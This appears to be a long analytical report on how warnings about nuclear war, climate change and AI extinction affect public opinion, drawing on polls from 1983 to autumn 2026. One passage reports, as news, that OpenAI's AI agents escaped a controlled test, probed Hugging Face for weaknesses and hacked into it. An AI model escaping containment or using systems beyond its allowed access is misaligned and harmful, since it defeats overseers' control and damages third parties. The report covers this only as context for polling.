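Schofield and Pavelchak recorded many of the same changes among people who had not watched, and they suggest that the weeks of controversy caused some of them. Other news from that autumn could also have contributed, since the survey had no group that the publicity had not reached.

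Polls from 1983 help separate the film's effect from that of other news. *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023) collects polls that asked Americans, in the same words each time, how much they worried about nuclear war. The share who said "a lot" rose from 51% in June to 59% in late September, three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. It was 60% in early December, after the film. The 1-point rise over the period that included the broadcast and all its publicity could easily be chance. Many people may already have been about as worried as they were going to get.

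The film seems to have had more effect on priorities. In an early December poll, 18% of respondents named a nuclear issue as the country's top concern, compared with an average of 9% across that year's polls. However, the question wording varied, and 52% still named the economy.

Those December polls also followed an article much closer to Coxon's thread, which the astronomer Carl Sagan had published on 30 October in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. Sagan argued from his own team's calculations that smoke and dust from a nuclear war would darken and freeze the Earth. He warned readers that parts of the article were horrifying, and admitted that they horrified him too. In a box headed "Something you can do", he suggested that readers write one letter to Reagan and another to the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov. Powell points out how small this remedy looks beside the end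 of civilisation. The polls can't separate the effect of the article from that of the film, but the share of very worried people was almost unchanged after both.

*The Day After* may have had its most important effect on Reagan, which polls of the public would not detect. He watched it at Camp David in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Powell credits the film with helping to turn him towards arms control years later. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on his foreign policy and notes that he went on deploying missiles in Europe.

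### Who goes to see a disaster film

In the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, released in May 2004, global warming shuts down an Atlantic current and brings on a new ice age within days. In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz compared people who had seen the film with people who had not. Those who had seen it were more worried about climate change.

The film may have caused only part of that gap, or none of it, because people chose whether to go. Suppose 80% of the people who buy a ticket for a film about climate disaster are already worried about the climate, compared with 60% of everyone else. If the film changes nobody's mind, a survey the following week will still find the share of worried people 20 points higher among viewers than non-viewers. Researchers can reduce this bias, called self-selection, by comparing viewers and non-viewers of the same age,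 education and politics, but they can't match people on things they didn't ask about.

Researchers who studied audiences of later climate films tended to find an initial rise in good intentions. The psychologist Jessica Nolan studied cinema-goers and students who saw *An Inconvenient Truth*, Gore's 2006 documentary. Both groups knew more about global warming and were more willing to cut their emissions after watching it, according to *"An Inconvenient Truth" Increases Knowledge, Concern, and Willingness to Reduce Greenhouse Gases* (2010). But a follow-up survey a month later found that this willingness had not necessarily led to action, as reported in The Conversation's *Ten years on how Al Gore's An Inconvenient Truth made its mark*.

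Howell studied viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, a British climate film. Right after seeing it, they were more concerned, more motivated and more confident that they could make a difference, but all three effects had disappeared 10 to 14 weeks later. Coppock and colleagues, who waited a third to half as long, found that op-ed readers had kept about half of their change in opinion. Some of the film's viewers did change their habits, though others had limited options. Tenants, for example, had few ways to make their homes more energy-efficient. The audience was already far more concerned about the climate than the general public, so the result may not hold for people who wouldn't choose to see the film.

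### Carbon offsets near cinemas

Jacobsen (2011), in *The Al Gore Effect*, avoided much of the self-selection problem by looking at who lived near a cinema that showed *An Inconvenient Truth* instead of who had seen it. He also measured purchases of carbon offsets instead of survey answers. Offsets are payments, averaging about $100 here, that fund projects such as wind farms or tree planting to make up for the buyer's own emissions. Carbonfund, a non-profit seller, gave him the date and postcode of 12,902 purchases between March 2006 and March 2008.

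Jacobsen compared how much offset sales grew after the film's release in postcodes within 10 miles of one where it was showing and in postcodes further away. This method, called difference-in-differences, accounts for the fact that people near cinemas bought more offsets all year round and that sales were growing everywhere.

Suppose monthly sales in the distant areas rise 20%, from 50 to 60. Without the film, sales in the nearby areas should also have risen by about 20%, say from 100 to 120. If they rise to 180 instead, the extra 60 count as the film's effect, an increase of 50% over the expected 120. The real increase in June and July 2006, the film's first two months, was also about 50%, and Jacobsen's estimates ranged from 45% to 63% depending on the statistical model.

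This calculation comes closer to a causal estimate than Leiserowitz's comparison because people don't choose where to live based on where a documentary will be shown. It counts everyone in an area, whether or not they saw the film, so it doesn't matter that climate enthusiasts were the most likely to go. It assumes that nearby and distant areas would have followed the same trend without the film. The gap between them was steady just before the release and returned to its usual size afterwards, which supports the assumption, though Jacobsen had only three months of data from before the release. Sales also rose more the closer people lived to a showing, up to about 15 miles, but most of those differences could be due to chance.

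The estimate could still reflect something other than the film that happened only near cinemas that June. For example, distributors had favoured liberal areas. Allowing for differences in the areas' populations reduced the estimate only slightly, to around 40%.

By October the effect had shrunk to almost nothing. Each offset covered one year, so committed buyers should have returned in June and July 2007, but purchases did not rise again. Carbonfund had not reminded buyers that their year was up, and a well-timed email might have brought some of them back.

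The percentage increase from the film amounts to only about 182 extra offset purchases, worth about $16,000. Jacobsen estimates that if every other seller had the same increase, the extra offsets would equal a year's emissions from about 5,500 American households.

Opinion polls moved much more at the time. The share of Americans who believed that human activity was warming the planet rose from 41% in June 2006 to 50% in July, according to the Pew Research Center. The audience for Gore's film was too small to account for this rise. The film had taken about $20 million by the end of July, which at that year's average ticket price of about $6.50 means some 3 million tickets, or one for every 75 adults. If every ticket had converted a sceptic, the national figure would have risen by little more than 1 point. The rest must have come from the publicity, from other events or from chance differences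 between the polls. The same calculation can show whether a viral essay had enough readers to explain a jump in a tracking poll.

### Gloom in 63 countries

Climate researchers have argued for years about whether fear motivates people to act or makes them give up. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of encouraging climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was a "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of climate change. A control group read a passage of literature.

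Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies on scales from 0 to 100, and said whether they would share a piece of climate information on social media. Finally, they could do a dull task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second one. The researchers paid for a real tree for each page a participant completed, up to eight.

The gloomy message increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other 10 approaches. It did little for belief or policy support, which even the best approaches raised by only 2.3 and 2.6 points, respectively. It also reduced the number of trees people planted.

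The message appeared to lower support for climate policy among people who were doubtful or undecided about climate change. This is one of the few signs of backlash in a large experiment, but it is uncertain because the researchers hadn't asked participants for their views beforehand and had to estimate them with a statistical model. There were also few doubters, since the average level of belief was 85.7 out of 100.

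The approaches could have affected sharing and effort differently simply because posting takes a second, while working through eight pages of numbers takes patience. The approaches that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so people may have used up the time they were willing to give. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time, five of the other approaches increased planting, though some of the negative effects remained.

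They suggest that futility may also have played a part. Someone who has just read about collapsing ecosystems may think planting a single tree is pointless. The same person can still pass on a warning to get other people to act, without believing that it will solve anything. People may also have felt that agreeing to share was enough and skipped the tree planting. But in every group, those willing to share planted more trees on average, which counts against this second explanation.

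Gloom seems to do more to spread a message than to advance its cause. If AI warnings work the same way, frightening posts will get the most views, but view counts will be a poor measure of how much people are prepared to do. In a linked study, neither behavioural scientists nor members of the public could accurately predict how the 11 approaches would affect tree planting.

### Hopeful and pessimistic endings

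Researchers have also tested messages that differ only in tone or ending, with conflicting results. Brandi Morris and colleagues found that climate appeals with pessimistic endings engaged people more than those with optimistic endings, as reported in Reynolds (2020), *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic*. But *Optimistic Environmental Messaging Increases State Optimism and in vivo Pro-environmental Behavior* (2022) reports an experiment in which optimistic messages made people feel more optimistic and increased their pro-environmental behavior, which the researchers observed instead of relying on participants' own reports.

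A third experiment comes closest to a first-person warning, because its message came from a named expert. *Narratives of hope and concern* (2025) presented about 880 people with a climate scientist, Professor Wilson, who sounded pessimistic, optimistic or neutral. Participants rated the three versions about equally credible, at 5.01, 5.02 and 4.86. They also saw about the same level of risk and were equally willing to act, whichever version they encountered. The experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations, so it may have missed a smaller effect of tone. Coxon's bleakness may therefore have done little harm to his credibility, at least with people who had no other reason to distrust him.

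The conflict may arise partly because "hope" covers several different beliefs. *Hopium or empowering hope* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that people who were hopeful about specific actions were clearly more engaged with climate change. General hopefulness about the climate went with only slightly more engagement, and hope based on denying the problem went with less. These are correlations, and taking action may itself make people hopeful. In the experiments, which were fewer, messages about what people themselves could achieve looked promising, while messages about society's ability to solve the problem made little difference. This fits Witte's idea that efficacy matters more than cheerfulness.

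People who feel personally responsible still need a remedy they believe in. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), a later comparison of many approaches, found that telling people the size of their own carbon footprint did not change their behaviour, although environmental agencies widely promote this method.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Nuclear weapons had existed for 38 years when *The Day After* appeared, and most Americans already worried about them a lot. AI was much less familiar in 2022, when few people surveyed by the Existential Risk Observatory named it among the most likely causes of human extinction. So the first AI warnings probably had more room to raise concern than the film did. By September 2026 many more people had heard that AI might cause extinction, and Coxon's audience was somewhat more like the film's.

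The film could also show the harm. Some viewers left the room when fire swept across the farm belt. People had seen photographs of Hiroshima, and climate change has visible effects such as floods and dying forests, but nobody has a photograph of an AI catastrophe. Shumer described a harm that was easier to see than Coxon's, because readers can watch a chatbot do part of their job but have to take extinction on trust. The 1983 polls suggest that real events can matter more than descriptions of harm, since worry rose after the airliner was shot down and barely moved after the film. This is only one case, but it gives some reason to expect that AI systems breaking into real computers would alarm people more than an essay saying that they might.

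Coxon's readers had less guidance on what to do than the audience of 1983. The freeze was a single proposal with a national movement behind it, and an advertisement invited people to call 800-NUCLEAR for a kit on how to write to Congress and join a local group. Even so, people's sense that they could help prevent a war fell. Coxon's thread named no bill or organisation, so if it affected readers' sense that they could help, it probably reduced it more.

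Shumer's advice to buy an AI subscription resembles advice to buy a carbon offset, because a reader can make either purchase privately the same evening. The response to *An Inconvenient Truth* suggests that such appeals can raise sales quickly but briefly. However, an AI subscription should outlast an offset because it is useful to the buyer and usually renews unless cancelled.

The earlier films differ most from the essays in their politics. The White House criticised *The Day After* before the broadcast and afterwards presented its own arms policy as in line with the film's message, and viewers tended to interpret the film according to what they already believed. Overpeck describes two families followed by a television news programme: the Levys, who supported nuclear deterrence, called the film propaganda, while the Bartons, who supported the freeze, thought it was a slap in the face to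 the complacent. Gore had been the Democratic candidate for president, although Jacobsen found no sign that his film prompted fewer carbon offset purchases in conservative areas. Neither Shumer nor Coxon had held office or wrote on behalf of a party, so readers had less reason to accept or reject their warnings out of party loyalty. Coxon might soon lose that advantage, because politicians took up his cause within two days.

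## Polls around AI warnings from 2023 to early 2026

Researchers could separate the effect of *The Day After* from that of the shot-down airliner because pollsters had asked Americans about nuclear war in the same words before and after each event. Few AI polls have been repeated this way, and most capture opinion "at a single point in time", according to the website Our World in Data. The best exception on extinction is from the online polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans since April 2023 how concerned they are about the possibility that AI will end the human race.

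### What a poll series needs

A series of polls can provide some evidence that a warning changed opinion if answers shift just after it appears and nothing else explains the shift. The pollster has to keep the wording and the type of sample the same, since changing either can change the results more than most warnings would. The series also needs several polls before and after the warning. Suppose 30%, 33% and 36% of people say they are concerned in three monthly polls, a warning then appears, and the next poll finds 39%. Anyone who compares only the last two polls will credit the warning with 3 points, although concern was already rising by 3 points a month. Later polls show whether a jump lasted. The weeks around the warning should also be free of other big events, which is rare in AI news.

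YouGov gave a margin of error of 3.8 points for its spring 2026 survey of 1,099 people. That is wider than the usual 3 points because YouGov weights responses to make the sample resemble the country. A change between two such surveys could easily be due to chance unless it exceeds about 5 points.

YouGov's participants volunteer for its panel. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, excludes all such polls from a comparison of surveys on AI attitudes because volunteers can differ badly from the public. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. Pew Research Center, which recruits people at random, asked the same question and found 3%. This problem matters less for measuring changes in opinion than for measuring its level. If YouGov's volunteers are always 5 points more worried than the country, every reading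 is 5 points too high, but the difference between two readings is still right.

### Three years of the extinction question

| When YouGov asked | Very or somewhat concerned | Prominent warnings since the previous reading |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Open letter calling for a pause (March 2023) |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% | None |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Extinction statement (May 2023) |
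| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 36% | Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI (May 2024) |
| March 2025 | 37% | None as prominent |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% | The *AI 2027* scenario (April 2025), Amodei's jobs forecast (May 2025) |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 45% | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Shumer's essay (February 2026) |

In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause work on their largest systems for at least six months. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults about the risk of human extinction from AI, and 46% were concerned. YouGov's series began with this poll, after the letter, so it can't show whether the letter changed public concern.

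Critics objected that an earlier question in the same poll had mentioned the letter's fears of "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have frightened people into sounding concerned. To check, YouGov ran a second poll a few days later that asked about the letter after the extinction question, listed AI among nine possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly cause it. The result was again 46%. Support for the letter's proposed six-month pause was 69% in the first poll and 61% among people who saw the same wording in the second. Support may have faded within days, but the preceding questions had also changed, and only about 330 people saw that wording in the second poll.

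At the end of May 2023, senior figures in AI endorsed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, saying that the risk of extinction from AI should have the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. When YouGov asked its question again in November, 43% were concerned, 3 points fewer than in April, which is about as large a drop as chance might produce. The share who were not concerned at all rose from 17% to 23%, which is probably a real change. If the statement did make people more worried in June, that effect had gone by November.

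YouGov polled Britons much closer to the statement. Since 2016 it has asked them to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. The share who chose AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% just after the statement, and no other cause gained. But ChatGPT came out between the February 2022 poll and the statement, so the statement can't explain the whole rise. The share who expected extinction in their own lifetime stayed between 9% and 11%. Like the Existential Risk Observatory's readers, more Britons saw AI as a likely cause of extinction without thinking extinction was any nearer.

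*How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* (Nanji) reports that the American figure had fallen to 36% by late 2024, 10 points below its April 2023 level. The fall is too large to be chance, and it contradicts the idea that each warning raises concern permanently. If the letter and the statement did have lasting effects, something else must have lowered concern by more than they raised it. Millions of people used chatbots for everyday tasks like writing emails in 2024, which might have lowered concern, but no survey in the series tested this.

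Concern then rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025), slightly more than chance would usually produce. Two warnings appeared in those months. *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, included a version in which AI kills everyone, and Amodei made the forecast about entry-level jobs that Shumer later cited. But people also became more negative about AI in ways unrelated to extinction. Over the same period, the share who were very concerned about deepfakes rose from 58% to 63%, and the share who distrusted AI to give accurate information rose from 43% to 50%. The share expecting AI to be bad for society had been rising since December, from 34% to 47%. A message about extinction would not obviously make people worry more about deepfakes, so something broader probably caused these changes.

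*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In April 2026, after both the book and Shumer's essay had appeared, concern stood at 45%, according to YouGov's *AI* (2026). That was 2 points higher than in June 2025, a difference that chance could easily explain.

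In August 2025, just before the book came out, 16% of Americans picked AI as one of the three most likely causes of extinction, against 55% for nuclear war, according to YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That is a good baseline, but the poll that made headlines afterward, which YouGov ran for Yahoo in late October, asked a different question. Android Central (2025) reported the result as showing that most Americans think AI will one day destroy humanity. In the same poll, 61% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person can hold both views, but the combination suggests that many people will call almost any statement about AI's future "somewhat likely".

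So about as many Americans were concerned in April 2026 as in April 2023, despite a letter, a statement, a book and an essay with more than 80 million views. This is good evidence against large and lasting effects. It is poor evidence against short ones, because the later readings are between three months and a year apart. If warnings fade like the op-eds that Coppock and colleagues tested, a 4-point rise in the week of the extinction statement would have shrunk to 2 points by mid-June 2023, too little for YouGov to detect even if it had asked then. (By September 2026, concern had reached 61% among liberals but only 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.)

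### The week after Shumer's essay

Shumer's essay allows a sharper test because a poll closely followed it. The essay got most of its attention on X from 10 to 12 February 2026, and The Economist and YouGov interviewed Americans from 13 to 16 February, before any effect had much time to fade.

YouGov (2026) asked Americans about the essay's main subject. It found that 45% expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on the economy and 16% a mostly positive one, while 63% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States and 7% expected it to increase them. Software and finance shares were also falling sharply in the month of the poll, partly over fears about AI, which should have pushed answers in the same direction as the essay. Yet neither result had changed significantly since September 2025.

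But a poll of this size would miss an effect of a few points, and the essay probably had too few readers to move the national figure even that far. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the essay persuaded its readers. It does count against the claim that the whole episode, including the headlines and arguments, quickly changed public opinion about AI and jobs.

Later polls, which allow for slower effects, also show no sign of a surge in concern. In YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026), 49% of Americans expected AI to be bad for society a month before the essay, and 46% did seven weeks after it. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked a question almost identical to the one about AI and extinction, but about technology in general, and 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race.

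The poll question closest to Shumer's message is whether workers are concerned that they might lose their job or have their hours or pay cut because of AI. The share who were concerned was 35% in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. It was 36% in April 2026, after Shumer had warned everyone who works on a screen that they were next.

The share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their own industry did change. It fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025, then rose to 41% in April 2026. The 2026 poll included only about 500 workers, so a change needs to be around 8 points to stand out from chance, and the 10-point rise does. The essay may have contributed to the rise. But no well-known reassurance explains the earlier 17-point fall, so the share evidently changes for other reasons too.

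Quinnipiac University (2026) found a much bigger change over a longer period. In March 2026, 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points to 55%, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). Shumer's essay appeared only six weeks before the March poll, so some or all of the rise could have come in the 10 months before it. Since YouGov found no significant change in job expectations between September and mid-February, much of Quinnipiac's rise may have come before September, though the two companies reach people differently and word their questions differently. In a YouGov survey for CBS News (2026) in mid-May, a majority expected AI to take away jobs, as a majority had throughout the previous year.

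### The slow trend

Three organisations that recruit participants at random have asked Americans about AI more than once, and their results differ in shape.

| Survey question | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | | | 40% | | 31% | 39% |

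Nearly all of the rise in wariness reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT spread during that interval, and the open letter and the extinction statement both came out. Pew's annual question can't separate their effects. The 14-point jump has lasted, unlike the concern about extinction in YouGov's series. If the warnings of 2023 helped cause the jump, they left people warier of AI in general but not more afraid of extinction.

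Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a pattern more like YouGov's, with a high in 2023, a low and then a recovery. Gallup surveyed people in May 2026, three months after Shumer's essay, and the 8-point rise since 2025 is too large to be chance. The rise was steepest among adults under 30, from 36% to 47%. An essay about vanishing entry-level jobs might well affect them most, but so might their own experience of applying for those jobs.

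Expectations about jobs have moved more steadily. In Pew's surveys, the share who think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. In Gallup's surveys, the share who expect fewer jobs within 10 years rose from 73% in 2025 to 79%. Most people already held the opinions Shumer wanted them to hold before he wrote his essay.

The third organisation, the Annenberg Public Policy Center, interviewed mostly the same people twice, which makes its comparison more precise. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers a survey of 1,330 adults that began on 17 February, a week after the essay reached X, and one of 1,320 adults in June and July. The centre interviewed 1,241 people in both surveys. When two polls sample different people, some of the gap between their results is due to chance, and questioning the same people again removes much of that chance variation.

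Between spring and summer, the share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the country fell from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 65% to 68%. Neither change was statistically significant. Concern didn't keep building between the two surveys, but both came after the essay, so they can't show whether it raised concern initially. The figures would also fit a small rise in February that had partly faded by July.

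In the same two surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49% to 61%. Surveys of this size can therefore detect a real shift within four months, which makes the flat results on AI's overall impact more convincing. Unlike the essays, data centres also involved buildings that might go up nearby.

Individual opinions were less steady than the totals. Annenberg found a correlation of 0.64 between people's expectations of AI's impact in spring and in summer, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same relative position and 0 would mean that the spring answers did not predict the summer ones. Many people changed their answers, but the changes roughly cancelled out. Someone may correctly remember being much more worried in February but be wrong to assume that the country was too.

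### More concerned than excited

Pew asked Americans how they feel about the increased use of AI in daily life and offered three answers: more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. News stories often quote the 52% figure from this question as the share of Americans who fear AI, but it can't measure worry about extinction.

A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone and an excellent chance of curing cancer would probably tell Pew they are "equally concerned and excited". A retired man who is fed up with his bank's chatbot, and has never thought about extinction, would pick "more concerned". Pew's "more concerned" figure may not change if the researcher's estimate doubles to 20%, but it would fall if the retired man came to like the chatbot.

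A person's answer can also change when their concern stays the same. A student who is mildly worried about AI but thrilled by it, and then gets bored with it, will move from "more excited" to "more concerned" without becoming more worried. Some of the national change could have happened this way, since the share who were more excited halved from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026.

The results confirm that the two questions measure different things. Pew's figure went from 52% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, while YouGov's figure for concern about extinction fell from 46% in April 2023 to 36% in late 2024, the clearest movement in that series.

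Results also depend on whether a poll offers a middle answer. Roser notes that 37% chose it in Pew's latest survey. Only 9% in Pew's survey were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm, and finds 34% expecting good and 55% harm. Many of that 34% would probably have chosen a middle answer if they had had one, so the polls don't show that Quinnipiac reached nearly four times as many optimists.

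### From 46% to 4% in the same month

Polls about extinction itself can produce very different results, even when taken within weeks of each other. In April 2023, the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) surveyed 2,444 American adults, partly to check YouGov's results, and adjusted their answers to match the US population.

| What the question asked, April 2023 | Pollster | Share |
|---|---|---|
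| Are you very or somewhat concerned about the possibility that AI will end the human race? | YouGov | 46% |
| Is it very or somewhat likely that AI will do so? | YouGov | 44% |
| Do you worry a fair amount or more, in daily life, about AI's negative effects? | Rethink Priorities | 28% |
| Is extinction by AI at least moderately likely within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities | 22% |
| Is it at least moderately likely within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities | 9% |
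| Is AI the most likely cause of human extinction? | Rethink Priorities | 4% |

Rethink Priorities suggests that people may understand "concerned about the possibility" in several ways. They may be saying how probable extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand can truthfully say they are very concerned because the harm would be total, even if they haven't thought about it all week. Of the people Rethink Priorities surveyed, 72% worried about AI's effects only a little or not at all.

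Asking about likelihood removes some of the ambiguity, but YouGov's question set no time limit. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in the year 2700 can answer "very likely". Adding a limit of 50 years cuts the share by half, and a limit of 10 years cuts it to less than a quarter. The answer scales differ too. Rethink Priorities offered "slightly likely" as an option for people with a small doubt, while YouGov's respondents had to choose between "somewhat likely" and "not very likely". YouGov's tracker question also has no time limit. Many recent warnings are about timing, and a person who moved their forecast of catastrophe from 2100 to 2030 could give the same answer both times.

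Naming a danger also raises concern about it. In YouGov's second poll of April 2023, 43% were concerned about the human race ending for any reason. When YouGov then listed particular causes, 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. This is illogical, because nuclear extinction is one way the human race could end. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the tendency to find a detailed story more believable than a general one that includes it. The same thing may have happened in 2026, when 41% were concerned about "a technology" ending humanity and, a month later, 45% about AI doing so, although that gap could be chance.

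Adding an argument to a poll question changes the result much less than asking about something different. In its second poll, YouGov randomly gave people one of three versions of the question about a six-month pause. Support was 57% with no arguments, 61% with the letter's argument and 60% with arguments from both sides.

Voters can also think extinction is likely without treating AI as a top issue. The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues, according to *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026). A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but ranked two other issues higher. "Don't care" is a little harsh, since the question allowed only two issues and people can care about more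 than that.

Comparing figures across pollsters can therefore make opinion appear to change when it hasn't. Roser reports that in September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". That is 28 points above YouGov's 45% from April, but the two polls differed in wording and method. It is far easier to be concerned that something could potentially threaten survival than that it will end the human race, and Quinnipiac polls people by phone instead of online.

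## The September 2026 resignation and the polls that followed

Quinnipiac's 73% was one of many alarming figures published that autumn. In the five weeks after Coxon's thread, pollsters surveyed Americans about AI at least seven times, and YouGov also surveyed Britons. Many of the questions were new, so nobody knows how people would have answered them in August, but journalists mostly reported the results as a sudden change in the public mood.

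### From a resignation to a call for a slowdown

Coxon posted his thread on Tuesday 8 September. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He replied 83 minutes after Coxon's post, based on the posting times that X builds into post ID numbers, though Stanciuc dates the reply to the following day. Despite its best efforts, he wrote, the company still had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning a way to ensure that such an AI would do what people want.

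Hubinger's reply gave reporters a figure, 10%, from someone who was keeping his job. Two weeks later, *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reported the results of Reuters' own poll and mentioned both the resignation and Hubinger's figure.

Like Coxon, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, was in the news talking about extinction that Tuesday, when Joe Rogan's podcast released an interview with him. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes a newsletter, points out the timing in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) and thinks it made the whole affair look like a well-planned campaign. But he thinks Coxon arranged some press coverage, advocates and politicians then joined in, and nobody expected the thread to spread so far.

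By Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published a long essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which urged the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. Amodei and Altman were both calling for a slower pace within four days of Coxon accusing their companies of racing.

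This timing makes the thread's effect hard to measure. The first big American poll began on 13 September, when people had already had a day to hear about Amodei's essay. Worried respondents might have been reacting to Coxon, to Hubinger, to three of the most famous men in the industry, or to President Trump, who was dismissing the whole subject.

### What else was in the news

People had other reasons to worry about AI that month. Over the summer, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped from a controlled test and hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Reuters notes that neither company knew about it at first. Details were still emerging while pollsters were at work. On 16 September, The Express Tribune (2026), which also carried *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, reported that the agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses two months before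 the hack.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) introduces its September results as following "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". That could refer to the hack, the resignation or both, and many respondents probably didn't separate them either.

Lambert also mentions OpenAI's result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and which mathematicians had struggled with for generations. The result may have convinced some people that AI was becoming more capable than they had assumed, though a proof would frighten few people directly. The midterm elections were also less than two months away, and local fights over data centres were part of the campaign.

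No poll on AI and extinction seems to exist for August 2026, after the hack and before the thread, so nobody can separate their effects on public opinion the way the 1983 polls separated the effects of the airliner and *The Day After*. The only known poll from that month included a general question about AI's impact on society.

### New questions

Public First, a London polling company, interviewed 2,064 American adults online over three days for Politico's 13 September poll. The Express Tribune reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. These add up to the 63% cited in most news reports. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, and the remaining 15% or so presumably weren't sure.

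The majority includes people who chose "moderate". Without them it falls to 37%, and it is hard to know what they meant. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of extinction might call that a moderate risk, because 3% is low for most things but appalling for extinction. Someone else might use the same word for a 40% chance. Even "almost certain" is ambiguous if people were thinking about what AI *could* do, since a person can be almost certain that a loaded gun could kill someone without expecting it to. The question also asked about AI "eventually" destroying humanity, whereas Hubinger's estimate covered one decade.

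News headlines made these answers sound more emotional. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reported a judgement about risk as fear, and Landymore's headline described the majority as "now terrified". Nobody had asked whether people were terrified, and "now" implies a comparison with an earlier poll that doesn't appear to exist.

Public First also asked people about AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half thought the leaders sincerely believed it, and 26% thought they were marketing their products. This is the closest any pollster came to testing Coxon's main claim, that people inside the companies are privately afraid. Even more people might have thought Coxon sincere, because the leaders have products to sell and Coxon had just given up a job.

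On 30 September, Quinnipiac reported that 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned and 11% were not concerned at all.

The question's "could potentially" wording made it very easy to say yes. Roser summarises the result as 73% believing there is a risk to humanity's survival. Most of them probably do believe that, but most AI researchers would too, including many who are not especially worried.

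Quinnipiac then asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. Coxon's warning was mainly about machines that their makers can't control, so most respondents were more concerned about a different danger. The share choosing AI agents may have been far lower in the summer, but without an earlier poll asking the same question, there is no way to know.

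Two other American polls from the period covered broader questions about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults run by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, between 24 and 28 September. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and 8% said too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. This is closer to Coxon's subject, though harm can include financial loss as well as extinction.

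In Britain, YouGov (2026) ran the first poll on 10 September, two days after the thread. It asked people whether AI ending all human life was "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". A reader who took Hubinger's 10% seriously would surely say realistic, but so might someone who put the chance at 1%, so the question could miss a large change in how likely people think extinction is. About a week later, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked growing worry to that week's "series of warnings", which fits an effect of the whole episode better than an effect of the thread alone.

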